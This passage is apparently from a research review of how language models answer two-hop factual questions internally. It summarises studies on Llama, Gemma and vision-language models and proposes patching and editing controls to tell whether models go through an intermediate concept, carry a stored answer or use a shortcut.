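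These results are evidence against the idea that each hop must finish before the next begins. They don't show that the intermediate concept is unused, because a weak early prediction of Austin could coexist with a later lookup that takes Texas as its input.

### Entities shown as images

A vision-language model faces a similar timing problem when a question refers to a picture, because it has to recognise the entity before it can recall the fact. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 such models with text-only counterparts that were given the entity's name. It counted only questions where the vision-language model could identify the entity. Eleven of the 14 scored lower than their text-only counterparts, though some by only a few points. The gaps were largest in models that connect an existing language model to an image encoder with relatively little further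 training. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored 19 percent, compared with 30 percent for its counterpart.

Venhoff and colleagues tested when models recognise an object in an image by training a classifier at each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object the image showed. In three LLaVA models, accuracy was poor until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high at every layer, and these two models lost little or no factual accuracy when given images. The LLaVA models therefore seem to recognise the entity only after the early MLP layers that normally recall facts about it have run.

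The researchers then pasted the outputs of those early MLPs from the text model into the LLaVA models, using 100 questions per model that only the text version had answered correctly. This recovered 35 percent of the answers on average, compared with 16 percent for pasting them at random positions and 13 percent for back-patching. The gain supports early recall, but it does not show that LLaVA can retrieve the fact itself once it has an early representation of the entity. The pasted outputs may already have contained the fact, and the method chose positions where they were likely to favour the text model's answer.

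When a model writes out intermediate steps, what it recognized only in late layers becomes text that all the layers can then process. Prompting Pixtral-12B to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 36 to 48 percent with images, while its text counterpart rose from 41 to 45 percent. But LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by one point, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute partly to its less structured responses.

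## When do models reach the answer without the intermediate concept?

One edge in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph suggests that a model may link Dallas directly to Austin, without going through Texas. Such shortcuts are hard to rule out for natural questions because it is very difficult to check all of a model's training text for statements that combine the two facts. Researchers have therefore looked for natural questions where they can't detect the intermediate concept inside the model, and they have taught models invented facts that no earlier text could have linked.

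### How often Llama 2 shows each hop

In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for evidence of both hops in the three sizes of Llama 2, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 kinds. One was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate concept is Stevie Wonder. They paired each two-hop prompt with a one-hop version, in this case "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

The entity recall score measures how strongly the model represents Stevie Wonder at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". It is the log-probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of his name.

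To test the first hop, they replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller", or replaced "the singer" with another relation, such as "a plagiarist", and counted how often the original prompt had a higher recall score than the altered one. To test the second hop, they pushed the vector at the end of the phrase describing the singer slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for the one-hop prompt. Each test would succeed half the time by chance.

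| Test, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the intermediate concept more reliably, but they were no better at using it. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on at most 46 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent by chance. If the two tests, with success rates of 71 and 64 percent, were independent, both would succeed on 45 percent of prompts, so a successful first hop doesn't seem to have made a successful second hop more likely. This comparison is rough because the rates come from different layers.

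The share of prompts with a real effect may be much smaller than these figures. If the effect is always present in a share q of the prompts, and the test succeeds by chance on half of the rest, its success rate is q + (1 − q)/2, so a rate of 64 percent means that q is only 28 percent. However, Yang and colleagues changed a single vector at a single layer, and they point out that the full effect could be larger. Results also varied widely between kinds of question. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the second-hop test succeeded more than 80 percent of the time in all three models.

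The second-hop test can't establish which route produced the answer. A success shows only that a small push had an effect in the right direction, and a shortcut could still supply most of the answer's score. If the test fails, the push may have followed the logit lens's direction for Stevie Wonder while the model uses a different direction to retrieve his mother's name.

### What accuracy alone can show

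A correct answer to a natural question is even weaker evidence of two steps, because the training text may state the compound fact outright. Yang and colleagues followed their study with *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, a test designed to rule out shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yang and others as concluding that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success when they answer two-hop questions without writing out steps.

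If a model knows both facts and still gets the compound question wrong, neither a shortcut nor a two-step route produced the answer on that prompt. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often this happens on four tasks. Among questions where Llama 3 knew both facts, the 1B model got 72 percent wrong and the 405B model got 39 percent wrong. The instruction-tuned 405B model did no better than the 70B model.

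Some of those failures may come from the prompt format. Each prompt gave ten solved examples and then a new input, so the model had to infer the task, such as giving the birth year of a book's author from the title. When Khandelwal and Pavlick stated the task in words, the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70B model came much closer to closing it. The gap was also smaller for OpenAI's o4-mini (18 percent) than for GPT-4o (49 percent), but o4-mini can write out intermediate steps before it answers. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

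Higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that newer models take two steps, since a larger model can also memorise more compound facts. Longer chains are a better test because the training text is less likely to contain the answer to any given question. If every entity has 16 relations, each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 16. If a model reliably answered unusual three-hop questions without writing out any intermediate steps, its success would be hard to explain by memorisation alone. Its accuracy still wouldn't show what it represents along the way.

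### Two routes in the same model

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate concept inside Llama 3 3B, using only questions where the model could answer each step correctly. Their 18 tasks included facts, arithmetic and translation, such as giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one. They applied the logit lens to every token from the input onwards and recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate concept, which is 1 if the concept is the lens's top word and 0.5 if it is second. They measured how strongly the concept appears by taking the highest reciprocal rank across all layers.

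In 82 percent of the examples that the model answered correctly, the intermediate concept was either nearly invisible, with a highest value below 0.1, or very clear, with a highest value of at least 0.5. For the Spanish opposites, almost every example had a clear intermediate, such as "authentic" on the way from "bogus" to "auténtico". For the birth year of a film's director, almost none did, and the year appeared without any sign of the director. The trace of an intermediate value also differed between two arithmetic tasks with the same structure, one that added 10 to a number and doubled the result, and another that added 100 and doubled.

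Across tasks, how strongly the intermediate concept appeared explained only 22 percent of the variation in accuracy, and it often appeared just as strongly when the model got the answer wrong. So answering directly seems to work about as well as going through an intermediate concept, at least on facts that the model knows.

They also checked whether the visible intermediates affect the answer. They took a vector from a prompt that asked for a different word's opposite in German, at the point where that opposite was clearest, and pasted it into a Spanish prompt. The score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, and the score of the Spanish word for the pasted opposite rose by 0.20. The German prompt didn't ask for Spanish, so later components processing the Spanish prompt must have used the opposite itself. The score of the German word for that opposite rose by 0.24, so the vector also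 held the finished German answer or the request for German.

This is good evidence that a model can use an intermediate concept as an input, but the later step is translation, which re-encodes a concept instead of recalling another fact. The effects were smaller in the closest factual comparison, between the headquarters and the chief executive of a product's company. They were smaller still in examples where the intermediate concept had been nearly invisible to the lens, which suggests that the lens picks out a real difference between these examples and the others.

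### When adding one vector gives the answer

To explain why a model would use one route for some tasks and not for others, Khandelwal and Pavlick compared the vectors for inputs and answers. For each task, they looked for one fixed vector b that leads from any input to its answer:

answer direction ≈ input vector + b

The input vector is the average of the name's token vectors before the first layer, and the answer direction is the row of W_U for the answer's first token. They estimated b from 100 examples, then measured how closely the sums for the remaining examples pointed towards the correct answer directions.

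The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate concept was. This relationship explained 65 percent of the variation between tasks in Llama 3 3B, and an average of 66 percent over five models. If the input and the answer are related this simply, a model can reach the answer by adding b, without an intermediate step. With any linear map allowed in place of a single added vector, the relationship explained 52 percent. That comparison may put linear maps at a disadvantage, since 100 examples are few for estimating a matrix with millions of entries.

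The correlation rests on only 12 of the 18 tasks, because the other six had too few correct answers to include. Three of the 12 were versions of the opposites task in different languages, so they hardly count as separate observations. The measure of fit could also be high because a task's answers resemble one another, even if the model stores no link between each input and its answer. If the answers all have similar directions, as birth years may, adding b can land close to every one of them without connecting a particular film to a particular year.

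### Why an undetected intermediate may still be present

The logit lens can miss a concept that is present, as it did in Gemma, where the J-lens detected the state 15 layers earlier. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore repeated their analysis with a version of Patchscopes. The tasks showed broadly similar traces, but the relationship with the added vector explained only 30 percent of the variation.

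They also looked only for the first token of each concept. That token is usually the whole word for an English opposite, but typically just a first name for a film director, such as "Martin" for Martin Scorsese. A model may represent the director as a person without promoting "Martin" as the next word. Part of the contrast between the two tasks may therefore come from how easily the lens can detect their intermediate concepts.

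In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts about people. The amount of information the models stored and the new questions they could answer both suggested two-step composition, but classifiers trained to identify the intermediate person from the models' vectors failed.

When a lens doesn't find the intermediate concept, the model may have reached the answer directly, or the lens may have missed the concept by reading the wrong form, token or layer. To show that the model doesn't use the concept, researchers would need an intervention on it that changes the answer in known two-step examples but doesn't change it in the examples where the lens finds nothing.

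### Teaching a model two invented facts

For their main experiment with invented facts, Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, the researchers trained the models only on the single facts, each phrased 30 ways, and kept the two-hop questions for testing.

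The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o this way. All four learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the spouse's name first, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The two open models also gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other test answers.

Direct answers became possible when the facts reached the model in other ways.

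| Source of the two facts | Direct two-hop answers |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, stated in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

The middle two rows are weak evidence that models compose facts from memory. If one document says that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing, training teaches the model to predict Showing directly from Russ, without using Hay. If the prompt states both facts, the model can look them up there with attention and doesn't have to recall anything.

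The last row, which covers questions like the one about who created Kevin's favourite programming language, is much stronger. Llama 3 8B got the invented facts right more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have answered roughly 65 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. It answered only 20 percent correctly, so it usually failed to combine the facts even when it knew both.

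It is unclear why a model that can't combine two invented facts can combine an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues say the result surprised them.

### A concept as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the intermediate concept may be in the wrong form. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns that Hay was born in Showing. This training doesn't require the two representations of Hay to be alike.

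The toy examples so far have used one direction, T, for Texas. Under this hypothesis there are two. Let T_out be the direction that leads the model to write "Texas", and T_in the direction from which it looks up facts about Texas. The model has learned

Dallas → T_out

T_in → Austin

If T_out and T_in are perpendicular, the first lookup produces nothing that the second can use. If their dot product is 0.5, the second lookup receives its input at half strength, which may not be enough. Writing the word "Texas" solves the problem, because the model then receives it as an ordinary input token.

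This would explain how a lens can show a clear intermediate concept when the model gives a wrong answer. A lens that reads vectors as words is best at finding T_out, but the second hop needs T_in. The distinction would also fit the results of the swaps in Gemma, where replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" changed the capital the model gave, but making the same replacement at "is" made it answer "California". The two forms may overlap more at "Dallas", unless the directions already contained some information about the capital.

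Balesni and colleagues tried to force the intermediate concept into the model's vectors. During training, they rewarded the model for representing the spouse at layer 10 of 32, at the end of the phrase that describes the spouse. One version of the reward used the logit lens, which corresponds to the output form. The other compared the vector with the spouse's input vector. Neither version enabled the models to answer directly. But the models learned to represent the spouse only for the training questions. Since the vectors for the test questions never held the spouse in either form, the models' failure to answer directly is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

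### Identity bridges

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove that this mismatch prevents two-hop reasoning in a simplified one-layer model, and that one extra kind of training example removes it. They call such an example an identity bridge. It has the same entity as its input and its output. With a, b and c for the three entities in a chain, the training data are

a → b, b → b, b → c

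Without the middle example, the model learns both facts but keeps the internal vectors for a and b nearly perpendicular, so what it learns about b has no effect on a. Adding that example means a and b both have to produce b as their output, so training gives them similar internal vectors. When the model then learns that b leads to c, a leads to c as well.

Experiments with small models that they trained on invented symbols matched the proof.

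| Model | Identity bridges | Cosine similarity of a and b | Two-hop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | No | 0.006 | 1.7% |
| One layer | Yes | 0.913 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.016 | 0% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.964 | 99.7% |

The models fitted their training data about equally well in both conditions, so the difference lies in how they represented the entities. But a real model that used this solution would have nearly the same vector for Dallas and Texas, and so would have difficulty giving them different populations or founding dates. The entities in the experiment had no such competing facts. The test prompts also contained only the starting entity and the final relation, as if one asked for "the capital of Dallas", so the model never had to work out that it should go through the state.

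The result doesn't fully explain the failure with invented spouses either. Some of Balesni and colleagues' training answers repeat the name in the question, as in "Hay was born in Showing" after a question about where Hay was born. The model often had to produce "Hay" after reading "Hay", which resembles an identity bridge, yet it still couldn't combine the facts. The repetition may not have helped because an attention head could have copied the name from the prompt without bringing the two forms of Hay any closer.

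### Storing each fact twice

Even with the right form, the second fact has to be available in a layer that runs after the first lookup. Once the model has computed Texas in the middle layers, it can no longer look up a fact stored only in the early ones.

Johnston and colleagues calculated how much a model has to store under different ways of answering two-hop questions. Suppose there are N = 4,096 people and R = 16 relations, such as mother or boss, and each relation links each person to another chosen at random. Naming one of N people takes log₂ N bits, so each fact takes 12 bits. They cite earlier work that found transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter.

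| Way of answering | Calculation | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memory, used for both hops | 4,096 × 16 × 12 | 0.79 million | 0.39 million |
| An early and a late copy of every fact | 2 × 4,096 × 16 × 12 | 1.57 million | 0.79 million |
| A separate answer to every two-hop question | 4,096 × 16² × 12 | 12.58 million | 6.29 million |

The first row would require the model to use the same memory twice, which an ordinary transformer can't do. The second row is the transformation account with its requirements stated, and the third is a pure shortcut.

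They then trained transformers with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters on such questions and estimated how much information each one had stored. The results were most consistent with the models storing two copies of every fact. When the models wrote out the intermediate person, the results were consistent with a single copy. The estimates depend on a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, but the team measured only about 1.6 on one-hop questions, so they don't consider the fit conclusive.

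The researchers used new questions to test whether models store two copies of a fact. For example, they removed every two-hop question that began with Bob's mother from the training data but kept the single question "Who was Bob's mother?". If a model had one memory for both hops, the single question would be enough for it to answer the removed ones. A model with two copies would need to see the fact used as a first hop to store it early, and as a second hop to store it late. The results of all seven such tests were consistent with two copies. Some very small models instead memorised the two-hop answers one by one, even though combining the two facts would have worked better.

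The need for a late copy may explain the puzzle about invented and real facts. The invented spouses' birthplaces appeared only in single questions, so nothing in training pushed the model to store them in later layers. Real facts about programming languages probably appeared in many pretraining contexts, including ones where the text described the language without naming it. If this is right, composition should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented. Late storage can't be the whole explanation, though, because composition also failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the second fact into later layers. A model may need a late copy that also responds to the form in which the first hop delivers its result.

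### Answers stored with the starting entity

A transformer can avoid the late copy by storing more in each entity's vector. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove how large two such designs are for a chain of k hops, and add a third design that writes out its steps. The sizes below are for k = 2 and the same 4,096 entities and 16 relations, leaving out constant factors.

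| Design | What has to be large | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the next entity in each layer | MLP width, N × R | 65,536 neurons |
| Store every two-hop answer in the entity's vector | Vector length, R² × log₂ N | 3,072 numbers |
| Write out the intermediate entity | Vector length, R × log₂ N | 192 numbers |

The first design is the transformation account and stores a full set of facts in each of two layers. The second is the bundle version of the carried-answer account. The starting entity's vector contains the answers to all 256 two-hop questions about it, and later layers discard all but the relevant one. For three hops, that vector would need 49,152 numbers. The paper also proves that any model without written steps faces this trade-off between the size of its vectors and the size of its layers.

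Training can lead a model to store all of an entity's answers together in the entity's vector, at least for single facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found this in one-layer transformers trained on random facts, where the MLP selected the relevant answer for each prompt. They then froze the MLP, invented a new set of facts and wrote the new answers into the entities' vectors. The MLP selected many of the right answers even though it had not been trained on these facts, so it had learned a general rule for reading out answers that the vectors already held.

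When the vectors were too short, between 78 and 84 percent of the errors gave a different attribute of the right entity. Gemma's most common mistake on the capital questions, naming the state, fits the same pattern. The model may have completed the first hop but not the second, or it may store both the state and its capital with the city and select the wrong one.

The evidence from full-sized models is only correlational. For three Llama and Qwen models, a linear map from an entity's vector to the direction of the answer word gave the right first token for 53 to 55 percent of known facts, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. The researchers tested the maps on entities not used for fitting, but many of these could have had the same answers as the entities used for fitting. A map may therefore have partly learned, for example, what sort of person tends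 to come from London.

These storage estimates all assume random facts, which is the worst case. Real facts repeat. For example, every city in Texas has the same state capital. Storing the right capital for each of the 46 U.S. cities in the Gemma experiment would take about 260 bits (46 × log₂ 50), which is trivial for a model with four billion parameters. For questions as common as the one about Dallas, a model hardly needs to save space by going through the state.

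## Which controls would tell the accounts apart?

An experiment can tell the accounts apart only if they predict different answers after the same edit. By some middle layer, the vector at "Dallas" may hold the city's identity, its state and the state's capital. Under the transformation account, later components use the state; under the carried-answer account, they use the stored capital; and under the shortcut account, they use the city's identity. Each account's prediction for an edit therefore depends on which of the three the edit changes.

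Each edit in the table applies to the "Dallas" vector at that layer, unless the row gives another prompt or place.

| Test | Transformation | Carried answer | Shortcut | What the test separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paste the whole Oakland vector | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento | Nothing (uninformative) |
| Paste the vector of another Texan city | Austin | Austin | Austin | Nothing (uninformative) |
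| Swap France for Germany and ask for the continent | Europe | Europe | Europe | Nothing (uninformative) |
| Swap Texas for California, after removing any part of the two directions along the capitals | Sacramento | Austin | Austin | Transformation from the rest |
| Swap only Austin for Sacramento | Austin | Sacramento | Austin | Carried answer from the rest |
| Paste the Oakland vector but keep the state at Texas | Austin | Sacramento | Sacramento | Transformation from the rest |
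| Swap the state and clamp the rest of the vector in later layers | Sacramento, or Austin if the lookup happens at "Dallas" | Austin | Austin | Transformation, if the answer changes |
| Swap the state, with nothing removed, under several questions | All answers change | At most one changes, or all if the directions contain a bundle of facts | No answer changes | A single stored answer and a shortcut from the rest |
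| Paste the Oakland vector and freeze later MLP outputs | Austin, or Sacramento if attention heads do the lookup | Sacramento | Austin, or Sacramento if attention heads do the lookup | A lookup in later MLPs from a carried answer |
| Edit the weights so that the capital of Texas is Boston | Boston | Boston if the model derived the stored capital from Texas, otherwise Austin | Austin | Two steps from a shortcut |

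### Tests that every account passes

Pasting in the whole Oakland vector changes the city, the state and any stored capital together, so the answer becomes Sacramento no matter which one the later components use. The patch still gives an upper bound on what narrower edits at "Dallas" can achieve. If it fails, the information that determines the answer is somewhere else, and the narrower edits can't be expected to work either.

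Patching in a vector from Houston changes the city but not the state or its capital. A shortcut from Houston also leads to Austin, so the answer should stay the same under every account. A different answer would mean that the patch had damaged something, or that the model doesn't place Houston in Texas.

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* reports a close equivalent for chains of ten facts. The donor prompt reached the same intermediate entity by a different route and had the same remaining relations as the original prompt. Replacing only the part of the vector that identifies the entity preserved the original answer in at least 99.5 percent of cases, from the second pass through the layers to the fifth. Replacing the whole vector preserved it in at least 98.3 percent. The paper credits *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* with similar evidence for two-hop questions.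 These results show that the vector works the same way however the model reached the entity. But because the remaining relations matched, a vector that already held the final answer would also have preserved it.

The test becomes informative if the donor prompt asks a different question. For example, one could take the city's vector from "The largest city in the state containing Fort Worth is" and paste it into the Dallas prompt. If the vector holds a single finished answer, the model should say Houston. It should still say Austin if later components use the state, the city's identity or a bundle of facts about Texas.

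### Removing the capital before the swap

As the toy vectors showed, a state swap can bring in the new capital if the estimated directions for Texas and California have components along the directions for Austin and Sacramento. Researchers can prevent this by subtracting those components from both state directions before the swap. The edit then changes only the state, so only the transformation account predicts Sacramento.

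The hard part is finding the capital's direction in the form the model uses at that layer. A lens may miss that form. Averaging can't isolate it, because every U.S. state has its own capital, so averaging over prompts about Texas also averages over prompts about the state whose capital is Austin.

Questions that have the same answer for many subjects avoid this problem. Many countries are in Asia, for example, so one can average the vectors for Japan, India and Vietnam, subtract the average for several European countries, and get a direction that includes a stored "Asia" if there is one. One can then replace France's vector with China's, except along this direction, and ask the model which continent the country is on. The answer should still change to Asia if later components compute the continent from the country, but stay Europe if they pass on a stored continent. An answer of Europe would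 be weaker evidence than an answer of Asia, because whatever Asian countries have in common may also be part of how the model represents China.

Removing any part of a direction can weaken a swap, so this test needs its own control. One could remove an equally large part of the Texas direction that is unrelated to Austin and check whether that weakens the swap as much.

Shalev Merin removed overlapping directions in this way for two-step sums. The studies of two-hop factual recall described so far don't appear to include this step. Zahedi and colleagues, for example, used their directions without removing any overlap.

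### Swapping the capital and keeping the state

The reverse edit replaces Austin with Sacramento and leaves Texas in place. If the vector stores a capital that later components pass on, the answer becomes Sacramento. Under the other two accounts, the vector contains no capital to replace, so the answer stays Austin.

The size of this edit has to depend on how strongly the vector represents Austin. If an experimenter instead adds Sacramento at a fixed strength, later layers may pass it to the output whichever of the three accounts is true. A successful edit would then show only that the model can output an inserted word.

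*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes answer swaps in Claude. Zahedi and colleagues did not swap the answer alone in Gemma, so their results don't show whether the "Dallas" vector at layer 21 already contains a representation of Austin that the model can use.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a related comparison on 40 questions for vision-language models. Each question showed a national flag and concerned that country's capital, so the country and the capital were both unstated steps. Replacing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and replacing the capital as well gave better control over it. Replacing the model's whole internal state produced the target answer every time. Replacing the capital as well may have helped because the models had partly worked it out before the edit, or because the edit had only partly replaced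 the country. Replacing the capital alone would help separate these explanations.

### Clamping the rest of the vector

Another control is to paste in the Oakland vector but keep its state component at Texas, which brings in a new city and any new stored capital. The answer becomes Sacramento under the carried-answer and shortcut accounts, but stays Austin under the transformation account because the state hasn't changed. This edit complements the swap with the capitals removed, which replaces only the state. If the state's direction is accurate and a model uses only one route, exactly one of the two edits should change the answer to Sacramento.

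In the closest published test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainder of a probe and held the concept's lens coordinates fixed. A whole vector from the Oakland prompt, unlike their averaged probes, would also include a capital that the model had looked up for that question.

After swapping the state at "Dallas", an experimenter can also help locate the lookup by clamping everything else in that token's vector to its original value in all later layers. The model then can't write a new capital into the "Dallas" vector. If the answer still changes to Sacramento, an attention head or a component at a later token must be using the state directly. If it stays Austin, the model may compute the capital at "Dallas", where the clamp would erase it, or it may not use the state at all. Repeating the swap without the clamp separates these two cases.

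### One swap under several questions

If later components take the state as their input, swapping Texas for California should change the answers about the capital, the largest city and the governor. A single stored answer or a shortcut from Dallas can't explain changes in all three, but a bundle of facts can, just as it can explain the result of swapping France for China in Claude. Zahedi and colleagues tested only one relation for each kind of city, so Gemma hasn't passed even this weaker test.

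A question with the same answer for both concepts is a useful check for damage. France and Germany are both in Europe, so under any account, swapping one for the other shouldn't change the model's answer when asked for the continent. If the model answers "Germany" or "Berlin", the edit is pushing a word towards the output. For U.S. cities, one could ask which country the city's state is in, since the answer is the United States for every state.

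### Freezing later MLP updates

Pasting in the whole Oakland vector becomes informative if the later MLP layers can't respond to it. The experimenter first runs the Dallas prompt and saves all attention weights above the edited layer, along with the MLP outputs at "Dallas" and at every later token. The experimenter then pastes in the Oakland vector and runs the later layers with those saved values. Attention heads still move whatever the new vector contains, but they can't change which tokens they draw on, and the MLP outputs stay the same as they were for Dallas.

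If the vector already holds Sacramento, the attention heads can carry it to the last token. If an MLP has to look up the capital, from either the state or the city, it will still write Austin. But some heads, like the country-to-capital heads in Pythia, can do the lookup themselves, in which case Sacramento would appear whichever account is correct.

The top answer can also mislead, because the frozen MLPs may normally amplify Austin. If the heads carry 3 units of evidence for Sacramento and the frozen MLPs add 4 for Austin, the model answers Austin even though it was carrying a stored Sacramento. Sacramento's logit is a better measure, because it shouldn't rise if only an MLP could have produced Sacramento. Unfreezing the MLPs one token at a time would then show where the lookup happens.

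No study of two-hop recall discussed so far appears to have frozen both parts in this way. In one of the closest experiments, *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) intervened on the MLPs at the last token to test how the intermediate concept affects the answer. Interventions in layers 17 to 21 had a clear effect, but the control group showed almost none in any layer. The paper concludes that models use the copy of the intermediate concept at the last token to retrieve the second fact. Zahedi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Gemma. The models may differ, or the two methods may have changed different parts of the vector.

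Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, disabled MLP neurons in GPT-J that strongly activate neurons in later layers. Disabling the top 100 in layer 16 reduced performance on two-hop questions by 46 percent, and disabling the top 100 in layer 18 reduced it by 62 percent. The number of active answer-promoting neurons also fell, from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19. This fits a lookup that runs through several MLP layers. But they had selected the neurons for their influence on later ones, so some of this drop follows from the selection.

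*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) scores each component twice, by how much restoring it brings back the intermediate concept and by how much it brings back the final answer. A component that restores Austin but not Texas would be a good candidate for the second hop. But the paper measures the effect on the intermediate concept with a separate one-hop question, so a component might behave differently when the model doesn't have to name the state.

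### Editing the second fact

All the tests so far change the model's vectors. Another test changes the fact that the second hop needs. A researcher could edit the weights so that the model completes "The capital of Texas is" with "Boston", and then ask the Dallas question. If the model goes through Texas and uses that fact, it should answer Boston. If it has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, it should still answer Austin, because the edit leaves that link alone.

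This test can't distinguish a late transformation from a carried answer. If an early layer derives the capital from Texas and stores it at "Dallas", the edit also changes the stored capital to Boston. The test therefore shows whether the answer depends on the fact about Texas, but not which layer retrieves it.

Knowledge-editing studies routinely include this test, because they check whether an edited model also updates the conclusions that depend on the new fact. Their results vary widely with the editing method. Shi tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MQuAKE, a benchmark of edited facts and questions that depend on them. When the edited fact was the last hop, models edited by plain fine-tuning gave the new answer to 81 to 89 percent of questions. Models edited with AlphaEdit, which writes the fact into early MLP layers at the subject's name, gave it to only 2 to 12 percent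 when that subject was an unstated intermediate concept. A researcher who used only one of these methods would conclude that the models take two steps either nearly always or almost never, depending on the method.

Both conclusions could be wrong. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce a particular word, which it may then also give in answer to questions unrelated to Texas. In Shi's tests, the fine-tuned models kept only 26 to 42 percent of the original models' correct answers about other subjects with the same relation. AlphaEdit kept at least 93 percent. Its failures may instead occur because the early layers it edits have already run by the time the model derives Texas from Dallas.

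The layers chosen for an edit also matter. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* argues that the second hop draws on deeper MLP layers than a one-hop question about the same fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore inserts the same fact separately into layers 5 to 20, so that a copy is available whenever the intermediate concept appears. Yang, Fan and colleagues chose layers by how much the neurons in them contributed. In Qwen3-8B, their method averaged 58 percent accuracy on multi-hop questions, compared with 19 to 29 percent for three earlier methods that also edit MLP weights. When they left out the two most important answer-promoting layers, accuracy fell to 35 percent. Recall of the edited fact itself also fell, from 99 to 72 percent, so the edit's depth accounts for only part of the difference.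 Their prompts also encouraged step-by-step reasoning, so the scores don't separate recall through unwritten steps from reasoning written out in the response.

To tell a shortcut from a failed edit, the test needs questions for which no shortcut can exist. One could teach the model that some invented towns are in Texas, and keep only the towns for which it can then name Austin as the state capital directly. After the edit, there are three main outcomes:

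- The model answers Boston for the invented towns and for Dallas. The Dallas answer depends on the fact about Texas, provided that Oakland's state still has Sacramento as its capital.
- It answers Boston for the invented towns but Austin for Dallas. This is good evidence of a shortcut from Dallas.
- It answers Austin for both. The edit hasn't reached the layers that perform the second hop, so the Dallas answer is uninformative.

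Ordinary fine-tuning might leave few usable towns, since models rarely combine a newly learned fact with one they already know. Shi's own training method makes a phrase describing an entity produce nearly the same vector as the entity's written name. On the benchmark that Balesni and colleagues built from fictional people and real entities, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on direct two-hop answers from 17 to 49 percent. But the method could also make an invented town's state easier for the model to use than the Texas it derives from Dallas, which would make the second outcome weaker evidence of a shortcut.

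### Safeguards for every edit

A control edit along a random direction should change the vector by as much as the real edit does, because random edits can also change the model's answer. In the study of ten-fact chains, replacing a random part of the vector at the first pass through the layers produced the donor's final answer in 51 percent of cases, probably because a random part still carried information about the donor's entity. At the second to fifth passes, the real edits produced the donor's answer more often than the random ones, by 68 to 82 percentage points.

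Random directions may fail because they don't represent any concept, so a second control should insert a real but unrelated one. Shi taught models a new fact for the first hop, by fine-tuning and similar methods, then pasted a vector for the new intermediate entity into two-hop prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 21–28 percent to 54–55 percent. Pasting in an unrelated entity, or the old one, gave at most 20 percent accuracy in any of the three models. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), which studies reasoning that models write out, adds a control for position by patching the same activations into a random stretch of text. In the Dallas example, the equivalent would be to insert California at the word "containing".

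The strength of a swap should stay within the natural range. The simplest way is to give the California component the value it has in the Oakland run. If the swap works only at four or eight times that value, the model can respond to the direction but may not do so in normal use. Smaller edits also make dormant pathways a less likely explanation for the result, though self-repair can still hide a real effect.

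Researchers should select the best layer using separate data, as Zahedi and colleagues did in the split-half check on their one-hop tasks, because a sweep over 34 layers tends to favour a layer that scored well by chance.

Most of these experiments, though not the feature edits by Patel and colleagues, include only questions the model answers correctly, which leaves out cases where the second hop fails. In Gemma, that means 21 of the 46 U.S. cities. If the model answers "Florida" for Tampa, swapping Florida for Ohio might change the answer to "Ohio" or to "Columbus". "Ohio" would mean that the swap had only replaced the word the model was about to say. "Columbus" would be more interesting, because it would mean that a stronger representation of the state had let the model complete the second hop.

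*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* uses only the first token of each name, which doesn't distinguish New York from New Jersey, New Mexico or New Hampshire. To include names with several tokens, an experimenter could build directions from vectors at the end of the full name and score the probability of every token in the answer. Leaving those names out would limit the study to places with short names, which are often the most famous and so perhaps the most likely to have shortcuts.

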